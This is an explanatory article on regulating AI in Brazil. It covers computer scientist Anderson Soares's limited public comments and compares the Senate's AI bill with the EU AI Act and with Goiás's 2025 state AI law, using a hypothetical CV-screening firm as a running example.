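# Anderson Soares on regulating AI in Brazil without stifling innovation

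## Who Anderson Soares is and what he has said about regulating AI

Anderson da Silva Soares is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Goiás (UFG), in central-west Brazil, and a founder and director of its AI research centre, the Centro de Excelência em Inteligência Artificial (CEIA). CEIA builds AI systems with companies and public bodies, so Brazil's AI rules could directly affect its work. The Brazilian Senate approved a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (the Senate bill), on 10 December 2024, and the state of Goiás passed its own AI law (the Goiás law) in May 2025. Much of the argument over such laws is about how far legislators can protect people from harmful uses of AI before they make AI too expensive for Brazilians to develop.

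Soares has said much less in public about regulating AI than his position might suggest. His most substantial comments on AI policy date from 2021, before the Senate bill existed, and deal with jobs, access to data and copyright. No known dated source records him saying whether Brazil should have a general AI law, or commenting on the Senate bill, the European Union's AI Act or the Goiás law. He may well have done so in an untranscribed lecture or podcast.

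### His work at UFG and CEIA

Soares comes from Catalão, a town in Goiás, and works in UFG's Institute of Informatics. His research is in engineering rather than law, and in a June list of funded projects, UFG (2025) names him as coordinator of a study of how different settings affect the training of large language models on different graphics chips, and of a project that uses AI agents to automate customer support in business-management software.

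In August 2026 the Goiânia newspaper O Popular reported that a survey by the firms Deck and Nexus had ranked Soares the most influential Brazilian in AI, ahead of Alexandre Chiavegatto of the University of São Paulo and Anderson Rocha, a specialist in forensic computing. Soares told the paper that the result surprised him.

CEIA dates from 2019. Campos (2026), in *Diretores do CEIA da UFG recebem Ordem do Mérito Anhanguera*, names Soares and Telma Woerle as its founders and directors, and reports that it had more than 1,100 researchers and about 90 active projects in July 2026. Five years earlier it had 250 researchers. The headcount probably includes many students, since undergraduates on UFG's AI degree join projects from their first year and receive stipends. Soares said in 2021 that companies paid for these stipends.

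CEIA's staff typically begin a project by meeting with a company to work out what problem it needs solved, and the research then takes eight months to two years. Monteiro (2026), in *Projetos do CEIA-UFG devem transformar R$ 118 milhões em investimentos*, counts 50 contracts in 2026, worth more than R$118 million. The partners include the industrial manufacturer WEG and the electricity companies Enel, Light and Cemig. CEIA is also working with DGS Industrial to develop algorithms that would let a vessel for the Brazilian navy sail without a crew.

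The state government also funds part of the centre. On 25 June 2026 the governor of Goiás, Daniel Vilela, announced R$78 million for CEIA's expansion between 2026 and 2031. *Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento* (Paulo, 2026) reports that R$40 million of this will go to a data centre and a laboratory for autonomous vehicles. Vilela put earlier state funding at nearly R$50 million, roughly a tenth of the more than R$500 million CEIA has raised since its creation, if that total includes state money. Spread evenly over six years, the new funding is R$13 million a year, far less than the value of the contracts CEIA signed in 2026 alone. Some of those contracts are with public institutions, though, so the difference may not all be private money.

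### The appointment to the Global Partnership on AI

Soares's clearest link to AI governance is a two-year appointment to the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that brought together experts and governments to work out good practice for AI. He was one of six researchers Brazil's science ministry put forward.

The appointment dates from 2021, most likely the spring. The O Popular article that announced it is undated, but it mentions that Law 14.129, Brazil's law on digital government, came out "at the end of March". It gives no year, which suggests that the article appeared the same year as the law, which dates from March 2021. The timing also fits GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report*, in which the group, then 27 experts from 17 countries, looked forward to welcoming experts from new member countries in 2021.

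A two-year term from that spring would have ended in 2023, well before the Senate voted on its bill. The group continued, and *Working Group on Data Governance*, a page on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists a 2024 project on the role of government as a provider of data for AI. Soares had raised a version of that question in 2021, but nothing connects him to the later project.

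### Three terms from the debate

*Risk-based regulation* means that legislators sort uses of AI by the harm they could cause and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. They may ban a few uses outright. They allow high-risk uses only if someone takes extra steps, such as writing an assessment of the system's likely impact. Most other uses carry light duties or none. Two of CEIA's projects show why the sorting matters. One automates office work for an electricity company, and the other adapts health recommendations to each person's behaviour. They may use similar techniques, but a mistake in the health recommendations could hurt somebody, so a risk-based law would normally place heavier duties on the people who build or use that system.

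People use *proportional rules* to mean two things. Some mean that the cost of the rules should match the risk of the system, and others that it should match the size of the firm. Both uses came up at a seminar that the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, held in Goiânia on 7 November 2025. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarises the speeches. Gabriela Farina, a public policy manager at OpenAI, asked for an approach based on real and proportional risks. Eliomar Araújo de Lima, a professor and coordinator at CEIA, objected to applying the same standard to small, medium and large businesses.

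These two demands can conflict. A start-up with three employees that sells software for diagnosing cancer should face the full set of duties if they depend on risk, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much whoever wrote the code, but fewer if they depend on company size. Someone who calls for "proportional" rules without saying whether they mean proportional to risk or to size hasn't settled how to treat such a company.

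*Compliance cost* is the money, staff and time that a developer spends on meeting legal duties. The main argument for going easier on small firms is that part of this cost is fixed. Suppose an impact assessment costs R$200,000. That is 20% of yearly revenue for a firm that takes in R$1 million, but 0.02% for one that takes in R$1 billion. De Lima added at the seminar that Brazil lacks independent bodies to certify AI systems, and he expected this to make development slower and more expensive.

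CEIA has a stake in how AI is regulated. It develops AI with companies, and strict duties could make its projects more expensive or delay them. It also depends in part on a state government that has its own AI policy. Both facts are relevant when anyone from the centre, including Soares, speaks about regulation, but they aren't enough to infer his views or his reasons for them. CEIA's own interest is also unclear, since heavy rules might drive away its smaller partners while large ones such as Enel absorbed the cost.

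### What Soares has said, in order of date

In a 2021 O Popular article on his appointment to the GPAI group, Soares said that AI would abolish some jobs and create others, and that "we need to create policies to deal with this". He gave the earlier example of electronic turnstiles replacing fare collectors on buses, and asked, "Was there any concern about retraining the people who lost their jobs?" He wanted Brazil to show that it could organise itself to soften the effects of the change.

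Soares was calling for government action, and the remedy he had in mind was training for workers. Safety tests would not have caught the problem, because a turnstile that puts a fare collector out of work is working properly. One can support training and still favour either strict or loose duties for AI developers.

Soares also thought the GPAI group might recommend changes to Law 14.129. Congress had included a paragraph on charging for the use of public data, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. O Popular reported Soares's view that "the mechanism" would in practice make products that consume public data unworkable. He almost certainly meant the charge, not the veto. A fee that rises with the amount of data used falls hardest on products that need a lot of it, as AI systems usually do. It is unclear which change to the law he still wanted after the veto had removed the charge.

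Soares was more precise about copyright. He said that training AI takes large amounts of data, and that copyright holders do not own the data contained in a product but "can create obstacles to accessing and using this information". Copyright generally protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the underlying facts free. But a developer normally has to copy a text to train a model on it, so a right over the expression can also restrict access to the facts. Of everything Soares said in 2021, this comes closest to a complaint that law holds back innovation, but it concerns copyright, and he made it before there was a Senate bill to criticize.

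He also described the GPAI group's task, which included finding "the appropriate legal instruments" and the organisations best placed to reach "a harmonised approach" across countries. This is weak evidence of his own views, because he was explaining the group's mandate, which may not match his personal position. Harmonisation also doesn't imply light rules, since countries can agree on strict ones.

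The paper added that Soares agreed with the OECD's ethical guidelines for AI, published in May 2019, which are not legally binding. So in 2021 he accepted that AI needs some governance but left open how much of it should be enforceable law.

On 21 July 2026, Goiás awarded Soares and Woerle its highest decoration, the Ordem do Mérito Anhanguera. The Goiânia news outlet Jornal Opção covered the award that month and printed their answers as joint statements, so it is unclear who said what. They credited the state government with treating innovation as "a serious public policy" and called for more investment in people and computing infrastructure. They also hoped the state's planned innovation district would let talented people build careers without leaving Goiás, through infrastructure, mentoring for start-ups, and internships. Their published answers do not mention regulation.

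De Lima had also worried about losing talent when he spoke at the seminar eight months earlier, and he named excessive bureaucratic demands as a possible cause. He called the Senate bill too broad and warned of high compliance costs. He was CEIA's speaker that day, but his criticisms are his own and may not reflect the views of Soares or the centre. Colleagues at a research centre often disagree about politics, and the summary by Carneiro and Fernandes does not list Soares among the speakers.

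Two remarks by Telma Soares, a CEIA director, could also be mistaken for Anderson Soares's because they share a surname. Jornal Opção quotes her in reports of June and December 2026, and she is almost certainly the same person as Telma Woerle. She told Paulo that basic research everywhere grows out of public funding, and told Monteiro that CEIA anonymises personal data and follows Brazil's data protection law.

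The available evidence is one substantial interview from 2021 and a joint one five years later on a different subject, which is too little to show whether Soares's position has changed. He has not answered most of the contested questions, including which uses of AI should count as high-risk, whether a small firm should have lighter duties than a large one for the same system, and who should pay when a system causes harm. Even on copyright, where he saw a definite problem, he did not say whether developers should have a legal exception to train on protected works or should have to pay for a licence.

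## The bill the Senate approved in December 2024, compared with the EU AI Act

The Senate bill and the EU AI Act are both risk-based, but they differ most in what a developer must do before selling a high-risk system. Soares's colleague Eliomar de Lima has criticised the Senate bill in some detail, and most of his objections can be checked against the bill's text.

A commission of jurists began the draft in 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as a bill the following year. On the day of the vote, Senator Eduardo Girão asked for one more debate, with associations from the software industry, manufacturing and farming. The transcript, Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), shows that Pacheco refused because the jurists had already held 12 public hearings and a Senate committee another 14.

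Article numbers here follow the last committee text by the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*. Senators filed 45 more amendments on the floor and withdrew 14, so the approved wording may differ in places.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 1 exempts private non-economic use and systems made and used solely for national defence. It also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real conditions.

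Under Article 13, nobody may develop or use AI to manipulate people in ways that harm them, to produce child sexual abuse material, or to judge how likely people are to commit a crime from their traits or past behaviour. Public bodies may not give citizens a general score that unfairly limits their access to services. The article also bans autonomous weapons and the real-time biometric identification of people at a distance in public places. The biometric ban has wide exceptions that would let police use such systems to find missing people, recapture fugitives or serve arrest warrants.

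Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including hiring, selecting students, deciding who gets essential services, helping doctors with diagnoses, and driving vehicles in public spaces. A system is exempt if it does not influence the decision or only performs a narrow processing task. Under Article 15, regulators may add uses after public consultation and an analysis of the likely effects. Shortly before the vote, Gomes removed the systems behind internet applications from the list because he found the category too generic.

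Press summaries have got some of this wrong. Vilela, writing in the Brasília outlet BSB Capital, lists four levels of risk (excessive, high, medium and low), but the committee text defines only the first two, and all other systems fall outside them. Vilela also reports that the bill would prohibit systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, but the defence exemption probably covers most of these. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives facial recognition for mass surveillance in public spaces as an example of high risk, but real-time use is banned unless an exception applies.

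The bill is confusing on crime prediction. Article 13 bans assessing people's risk of offending from their characteristics or past behaviour, but under Article 14, some systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals count only as high-risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that either article applies to the same product.

### Supervision, fines and sandboxes

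Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the supervisory system. Existing regulators, such as those for health or energy, would write and enforce the rules for their own sectors, and the ANPD would regulate any activity that has no regulator of its own (Articles 45 to 48). De Lima warned at the Goiânia seminar that developers would have to deal with several regulators, which would raise their costs. That is true of a centre like CEIA, which works in both health and electricity, but a company with one product for one sector would mostly deal with one regulator. The boundary between general and sectoral rules may still cause problems, and a legal opinion published by the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) examines whether the ANPD's roles as coordinator and default regulator conflict.

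Article 50 of the bill sets the maximum fine at R$50 million per infraction or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, but the garbled drafting makes it unclear which limit would apply. For a firm that takes in R$1 million a year, 2% is R$20,000, while R$50 million is fifty times its revenue. Regulators would have to consider the offender's finances, but a small developer would still want the limit in writing. The EU AI Act is clearer, with a maximum for most breaches of the high-risk rules of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small firms.

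Under Articles 55 to 57, regulators must set up sandboxes, in which they may waive their own rules while a company tests a product. Small firms, start-ups and research institutions get priority. De Lima asked for more operational detail, and he was right that there is little. The bill sets no deadline for opening a sandbox and leaves the application procedure to later regulation. Participants stay liable for any harm they cause to others under both the bill and the EU AI Act, but only the EU Act protects a company from administrative fines if it follows the supervisor's guidance in good faith.

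### The EU timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay these duties and extend to mid-sized companies some of the relief that small companies already had.

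Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal in May 2026. They set 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Both institutions had to formally adopt the deal before August 2026 for the delay to take effect in time.

### A company that screens job applicants

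Suppose a ten-person company in Goiânia sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. Hiring is a high-risk use under both the Senate bill and the EU AI Act. The EU AI Act would apply to the company only if it sold the software in the EU or if employers there used the rankings.

Under the Senate bill, the company would have to:

- assess the software's impact on fundamental rights before putting it on the market, keep the assessment up to date, share it with the regulator and publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets (Articles 25 to 28);
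- keep records of how it governed the development, log how the software operates and test its safety (Article 18);
- take steps against discriminatory bias and give employers enough information to interpret the rankings (Article 18);
- report serious incidents, and tell the regulator about unexpected risks to people's rights (Articles 25 and 42).

The employer would also have duties, including checking for accuracy and discrimination and recording how far humans supervised the results. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request a human review.

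Under the EU AI Act, the company would have to:

- run a risk management system and check the quality of its training data (Articles 9 and 10);
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give employers instructions (Articles 11 to 13);
- design the software so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure (Articles 14 and 15);
- set up a quality management system (Article 17);
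- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the software in an EU database (Articles 43 and 47 to 49);
- appoint a representative in the EU, since it is based outside (Article 22);
- monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73).

The European list is longer because the EU regulates high-risk AI much as it regulates machinery or medical devices. The developer must show that the product meets the requirements before selling it. The Senate bill does not require a conformity assessment, CE mark or quality management system, and developers need only make "reasonable efforts" to carry out the measures in Article 18.

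The bill is stricter than the EU AI Act about the impact assessment. In the EU, only certain users of high-risk systems must assess the impact on fundamental rights. These are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. Neither the Goiânia company nor an ordinary private employer would have to. The company would still have to consider risks to fundamental rights in its risk management, but it would not have to publish its conclusions.

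If the company added a feature that reads applicants' emotions in video interviews, the Brazilian bill would allow it as a high-risk use, but the EU would ban it. The EU AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment.

This comparison also weakens de Lima's complaint about the lack of independent certifiers. Article 34 allows regulators to accredit them but does not make a certificate a condition of sale. Even in the EU, this company could normally carry out its own conformity assessment. The shortage would become a serious problem if Brazilian regulators later made outside certification compulsory.

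In *Complementação de Voto*, the report presenting his 28 November 2024 version of the bill, Senator Gomes argued that the bill was moving away from Europe's precautionary approach. He had just made the preliminary risk assessment, in which a developer works out how risky its system is, a recommended practice rather than a duty. He was right about the procedures, but the lists of banned and high-risk uses remain close to Europe's, and the impact assessment must still be done before the product reaches the market.

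### Whether the definition is too broad

De Lima told the seminar that the bill's definition of AI was so broad that it would create legal uncertainty and make it harder for developers to plan. The definition is broad, but it is nearly the same as the EU's, and both resemble the OECD's. The EU also explains that its definition should not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Senate bill has no such explanation, so a company whose program sorts applicants by a fixed formula has less guidance on whether the law applies to it.

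Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed limiting the definition to models too complex to analyse. Gomes rejected this because it could narrow the law's reach too much. His concern is justified in hiring, where a simple statistical model that gives applicants points for their postcode and age can discriminate just as badly as a large neural network. Carvalho's wording would have exempted the simple model because it is easy to analyse.

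A broad definition also costs developers less than de Lima suggested, because the expensive duties depend on how people use the system. A program that recommends songs would be AI under Article 4 but would need no impact assessment. People would still have a right to know when they are interacting with AI, whatever the risk, and developers would still have to mark synthetic content and comply with the copyright rules.

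The uncertainty de Lima worried about comes more from the high-risk list. Several entries depend on a "relevant risk" that the bill does not define, and regulators can add uses later. De Lima suggested more objective criteria, such as technological maturity, which engineers measure on a scale from basic research to a proven product. Using maturity would make classification more predictable, but it is the wrong measure of risk. A mature hiring system can do more harm than a prototype because more employers use it.

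He also worried that the ban on real-time biometric identification would hold back computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The ban covers only systems that identify people at a distance in public places. It would not affect software that counts cars or spots defects on a production line, so it looks like a narrow restriction on the field.

### Whether every firm faces the same yardstick

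De Lima thought a single standard for all firms was especially worrying in Brazil, where most businesses are small. Joel Matos of the Instituto Euvaldo Lodi, an industry-backed innovation institute, made the same criticism at the seminar.

Several of the bill's provisions vary with a company's size or type, so this claim is wrong if taken literally. Article 67 requires sectoral regulators to set different criteria for systems offered by microenterprises, small companies and start-ups that help develop the national technology industry. Article 56 allows regulators to cut the regulatory costs of small firms in connection with the sandboxes. Article 7 tells the ANPD to consider a company's size when it sets deadlines for explaining decisions, and Article 26 allows simpler impact assessments for some types of developer.

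But none of these articles specifies which duties the Goiânia company can skip. Articles 18 and 25, which contain the main high-risk duties, have no exemption based on size. The relief depends on rules that regulators have yet to write, and Article 67 sets no deadline for them. De Lima's case would have been stronger if he had said that the bill provides for a different standard for small firms but doesn't define it.

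Article 67 also combines the two meanings of "proportional". Regulators must consider how many users a system affects, so a three-person firm whose software screens a million applicants might get less relief than one with a few local clients. This seems sensible, since the harm grows with the number of applicants, and regulators can infer little about it from the size of the firm.

CEIA could benefit from Article 73, which provides simplified rules for projects that companies carry out in partnership with scientific and technological institutions. The article is not limited to small companies, so a joint project between CEIA and Enel could qualify. A start-up working alone might have to rely on Article 67. Carneiro and Fernandes do not mention this in their summary of De Lima's testimony.

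### The argument over costs

De Lima concluded that the bill "protects well, but innovates little", and that Brazil would end up importing more AI and developing less. Rodolfo Fücher of ABES, the software industry association, said that Europe's similar rules had driven investment away. The seminar summary includes no estimate from either man of what compliance would cost a Brazilian developer, so it's hard to tell whether the bill would merely inconvenience small firms or put them out of business.

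Article 28 requires companies to publish only the conclusions of their impact assessments and protects trade secrets, so Matos was wrong to object that they would have to publish the assessments in full. His complaint about constant reassessment is better founded, because Article 26 requires updates throughout a system's life.

Developers probably have their best case on copyright. Fücher called it technically impossible to list and license every item of training data. Article 62 requires only a summary of the protected content, but Article 65 requires developers to pay the rights holders, which means they have to identify them. Research institutions may mine protected works without permission only for non-commercial purposes, so CEIA's contracts with companies would probably not qualify. This is the only part of the bill that directly addresses a complaint Soares made in 2021.

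Supporters of regulation argue that it doesn't have to hold back innovation. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, cite Pix, the instant-payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. Bruno Bioni and Laura Schertel Mendes sat on the commission of jurists that wrote the first draft of the bill, so they are partly defending their own work. Pix shows that a Brazilian regulator can impose rules on an industry and still get rapid innovation. But the central bank also built the payment system, which gave companies something valuable to connect to, while the Senate bill mostly imposes duties on developers. The bill's nearest equivalent to Pix is a software library to help developers label synthetic content, which is far less useful.

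Bioni and colleagues also point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives asked the US Congress for extensive regulation in 2023, but that the industry was telling Congress something very different two years later. They attribute this partly to the industry's realignment with the Trump administration. The reversal is a reason to be wary when large companies say that rules would stifle innovation, as OpenAI's Gabriela Farina did in Goiânia. It gives little reason to doubt the same claim from a ten-person company that never asked for regulation.

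Gomes replied in 2025 that companies had kept investing in Brazil after the Senate vote. That is some evidence against the prediction that the bill would immediately scare off investors. It can't show what effect the law would have once in force, because no company has yet had to comply with it and investors may expect the Chamber to soften it. Total investment could also rise while small developers struggled, for instance if foreign companies built large data centres.

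The Chamber's special committee heard these arguments at 12 hearings between May and September 2025. In its report on the hearings, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) found support for a Brazilian path between American self-regulation and Europe's more centralised model, in which regulation and innovation complement each other. Bioni co-founded the organisation, so its reading is not neutral. Speakers at the Goiânia seminar a few weeks later were much more critical.

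### Where the bill stands

There is no report of a Chamber vote on the bill as of early December 2026. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because he wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any changes the deputies make will send the bill back to the senators. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

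At a forum in Lisbon in June, Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI, in the words of PB Agora's headline, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). He presumably meant a law that can change with the technology. The Senate text already partly allows for this, since regulators can revise the high-risk list and must advise Congress every four years on whether the law needs updating.

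On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The latest news, reported on 27 November in Prado's *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026), is that the bill's rapporteur had visited large technology companies at public expense. The "PL das Big Techs" in that headline is a separate bill.

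Companies that want to prepare have only the Senate's version to work from. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, based its guide for businesses on that version and warned that the text could still change.

Under Article 79, the bans would start 180 days after publication, but most high-risk duties and the fines would start only after 730 days. For about 18 months, the bans would apply without the bill's own fines to enforce them. If the law were published in March 2027, the Goiânia company would have until about March 2029 to comply, more than a year after the date European negotiators agreed on for the same kind of software.

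## The 2025 AI law of Goiás

The Goiânia company that screens job applicants may not have to comply with a federal AI law until 2029, but it must already follow a state law. Ronaldo Caiado, then governor of Goiás, proposed the law and signed it on 19 May 2025, and it took effect that day. The aims in Article 1 of Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025) are to promote technological development and open AI, protect fundamental rights, encourage safe uses of AI in government, and make the state a centre of innovation. Most of the 79 articles deal with funding, training, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

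Article 2 bars public authorities from presuming that a lawful technology is risky while developers are still working on it or before anyone uses it. The Senate bill takes the opposite approach, with a list of high-risk uses that would cover a new product from the day of its launch. The state's approach is closer to what Eliomar de Lima of CEIA asked for at the Chamber's seminar. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, he wanted a leaner law that focused on guidelines, and thought it better to judge the level of risk after the fact. He also cited Goiás as a pioneer for having an AI law.

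### Open models, computing power and training

Under Article 4, the state government must prefer open-source software and open AI models in all its AI projects, unless the responsible department gives a technical reason not to. An open model is one that its developer releases for others to run and adapt. The law is vague about how open a model must be, because Article 3 accepts both permissive and non-permissive licences. The stated reasons for the preference are competition, security, easier auditing and technological sovereignty. It could also help local developers, who can adapt an open model instead of training their own or paying a foreign supplier for every use.

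Computing power is the other big expense. Article 49 creates a state centre for open computing, in collaboration with CEIA. The centre is supposed to offer capacity to researchers, students, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, free or through partnerships. Article 24 lets the government give data centres tax breaks, cheaper credit and priority in environmental licensing.

The law also creates two regulatory sandboxes. The general one is open to companies, universities and research centres, and gives extra weight to projects that use open software. The other is for autonomous agents, which the law defines as systems that make their own decisions and act without continuous human supervision. Anyone testing an agent there must limit what it can do, get users' informed consent and be able to shut it down at once. Agents that pass can get a certificate that entitles them to simpler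 regulatory treatment in the state.

Article 55's training provisions cover technical courses, teachers and workers whose jobs are at risk from automation. The government must carry out a study to identify these workers and plan how to get them back into the economy. State schools are to teach AI as an elective or as part of other subjects.

### The safeguards

Article 6 leaves private companies free to develop, sell and use AI for any lawful purpose. The CV-screening company needs no impact assessment. Under Article 8, people have a right to know in advance, free of charge, that a system is making a decision and for what purpose. If the decision significantly affects them, they can also ask for the facts it relied on, but not for the system's rules or reasoning.

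None of this applies if a human makes the final decision. An employer who glances at the software's ranking and rejects everyone below tenth place has formally made the final decision, so the rejected applicants would probably have no claim under Article 8. The Senate bill is much harder to avoid, because it generally applies even if the ranking only influences the decision.

Article 8 also permits statistical risk analysis in fields such as insurance, credit and public security, as long as the evidence supports the conclusion. In those cases it bans only discrimination by ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or gender. The list leaves out age and disability, although other laws may protect people on those grounds.

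People who use public services get stronger rights. Article 12 entitles them to the factual reasons for a decision and to a human review on appeal. For essential services, a human must review the decision before it takes effect.

Alexandre (2026) reports in *Conheça ZAIA, IA que promete aprovar crédito para microempreendedores em 24 horas* that an AI system at GoiásFomento, the state's development lender, is supposed to approve loans to very small businesses within a day. The lender's president expects the approval rate to triple from about 12%, which would still leave almost two-thirds of applicants without a loan. Suppose the system turns down a woman who runs a snack bar because it has an outdated figure for her income. If the decision was automated, Article 8 of the law would let her contest the figure and ask for a review. She could insist on a human reviewer only if a loan from a state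 lender counts as a public service under Article 12.

Other parts of the law are surprisingly strict. Outside the sandbox, Article 44 requires human supervision of autonomous agents. It also requires periodic audits by accredited independent third parties, apparently where the agents could harm fundamental rights. Article 48 covers devices that run AI locally, from medical equipment to household appliances. Their developers, operators and distributors must provide strong encryption, automatic security updates and auditable technical documentation. Neither article exempts small firms, so a start-up that makes a robot vacuum cleaner would have to do all this.

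De Lima's warning about the lack of independent certifiers therefore applies better to the Goiás law than to the Senate bill. But the Goiás law sets no fines and does not say who should enforce these duties. Article 9 has the same weakness. It bans AI whose purpose is contrary to fundamental rights or public order but gives no examples, and it seems not to cover systems that cause harm by accident.

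### The council and CEIA's seat

Article 27 creates an AI ethics and innovation council, the Núcleo de Ética e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial (NEI-IA), inside the state's General Secretariat of Government. The council is formally advisory, but it runs the general sandbox, decides who gets priority at the computing centre, and reviews departments' reasons for not using open models.

The law guarantees CEIA a seat. Caiado appointed Telma Woerle de Lima Soares to it in Estado de Goiás' *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025* (2025), with Nadia Felix Felipe da Silva as her deputy. The full name shows that Telma Woerle and Telma Soares are the same person. Anderson Soares is not a member.

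Soares is not known to have helped draft the law or commented on it. His only known links to it are through CEIA, which has the council seat and a role in the computing centre, so it would be a mistake to treat the law as his programme. Its training and computing provisions resemble what he asked for in 2021 and, with Woerle, in 2026, but many people who disagree about regulation would support such provisions. Soares is also not known to have said whether public investment, computing power or open models matter more to Brazilian developers than the restrictions they face.

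CEIA's seat creates a potential conflict of interest. The centre could apply to the sandbox or ask for computing time while its representative helps decide on those requests. The law has no rule on when council members must recuse themselves, though the council could adopt one in its internal rules.

### What a state may regulate

Brazil's constitution reserves some subjects for federal law, including civil law, informatics and the protection of personal data (Article 22). The federal government and the states both legislate on others, such as consumer protection, the environment, education, science and innovation (Article 24). On these shared subjects, Congress sets general rules and the states add detail. If Congress has set none, a state can legislate fully, but a later federal law suspends any part of the state law that contradicts it.

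In *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205*, the state's attorney general, Rafael Arruda Oliveira (2025), argues that the Goiás law stays within these limits. He writes that it governs the state's own administration, contracts, training and incentives, and leaves questions such as civil liability for harm to Congress. He adds that the Supreme Court presumes a state law valid when no federal law conflicts with it or exhausts the subject. Congress has been considering AI bills since 2019 without finishing one, which he thinks is too slow for the technology, and he expects a state law to give investors some certainty in the meantime.

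This argument is convincing for most of the law, since Goiás can surely decide what software its own departments buy and what its schools teach. Oliveira also maintains that the law does not create a general, binding regime for AI, but this is less convincing for Article 48, which imposes duties on everyone who makes or distributes a certain kind of device. He doesn't discuss the federal government's exclusive power over informatics, probably the most obvious ground for a challenge.

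He goes too far in concluding that a national AI law would leave the Goiás law fully in force. If the Senate bill passed, the CV-screening company would have to meet its federal duties regardless of any exemption in Article 8 of the state law. Similarly, Goiás can waive only its own rules in the sandboxes, so a start-up testing a diagnostic tool would still have to satisfy the federal health regulator and comply with federal data protection law.

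Bernardes (2026), in *Caiado defende marco regulatório para IA e critica proposta do governo*, reports that Caiado, as a presidential hopeful, also argued for a national regulatory framework for AI in July 2026, after meeting representatives of broadcasters and newspapers. He said that Brazil needed to hold people responsible for misusing AI, and he criticised the federal government's proposal.

### Whether the law is deregulation

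Bioni and colleagues call the Goiás law deregulation and compare it to Texas's efforts to attract companies from Silicon Valley. They fear that a national version would leave Brazil exporting data and natural resources while importing AI systems that don't suit the country.

Their first complaint is that the law puts the rights of developers and operators ahead of those of the people AI affects. This is partly unfair, since the chapter they have in mind also covers the rights of "users and non-users". But the exemption for human decisions makes those rights easy to avoid. Article 8 also exempts systems used solely for security, which probably includes some police systems. Bioni and colleagues mention faulty facial recognition in Goiás, and the article might not help someone misidentified by such a system.

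They also object that the law tries to attract data centres without clearly reserving computing capacity for Brazilian industry or universities. The law sets no such quota. Under Articles 25 and 51, researchers and smaller companies are to get access, but only at public facilities. A foreign company could take the tax breaks for a private data centre without sharing any of its capacity.

Their worry about political interference in the council looks justified. Four of its ten full members represent the state government, and one of the four chairs it. Three more are AI experts, whom the governor can apparently choose freely because the law sets no procedure for nominating them. Article 29 requires parity between the public sector and everyone else, and the council satisfies this only if CEIA, which is part of a federal university, counts as public.

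"Deregulation" is a slightly odd word for a law that added duties where Goiás had no general AI law before. It better describes what Bioni and colleagues were arguing against, which was the prospect of Congress adopting the Goiás text instead of the Senate bill.

In August 2026, Costa (2026), a reporter at the investigative outlet Agência Pública, criticised how the law passed. In *Candidato à Presidência, Caiado transformou Goiás em laboratório de leis*, she wrote that the state had approved two laws, each within 48 hours and without debate, on subjects that Congress was still discussing. The laws covered AI, data centres and critical minerals, and she reported that the projects were of interest to Google and Amazon. There is no known separate reply from the state government, and Oliveira's note predates her report by more than a year.

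The state assembly passed the law unanimously, according to *IA com sotaque goiano*, an opinion article in O Popular. The vote shows broad political support, but deputies can all vote for a text that few of them have had time to study. Forty-eight hours is very little time for 79 articles, especially compared with the Senate bill's long series of public hearings. More time might have revealed the gap in enforcement.

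The law's data centre incentives could clearly benefit large technology companies such as Google and Amazon, which build many data centres. But its preference for open models should work against Google's Gemini, which is proprietary.

### Results since 2025

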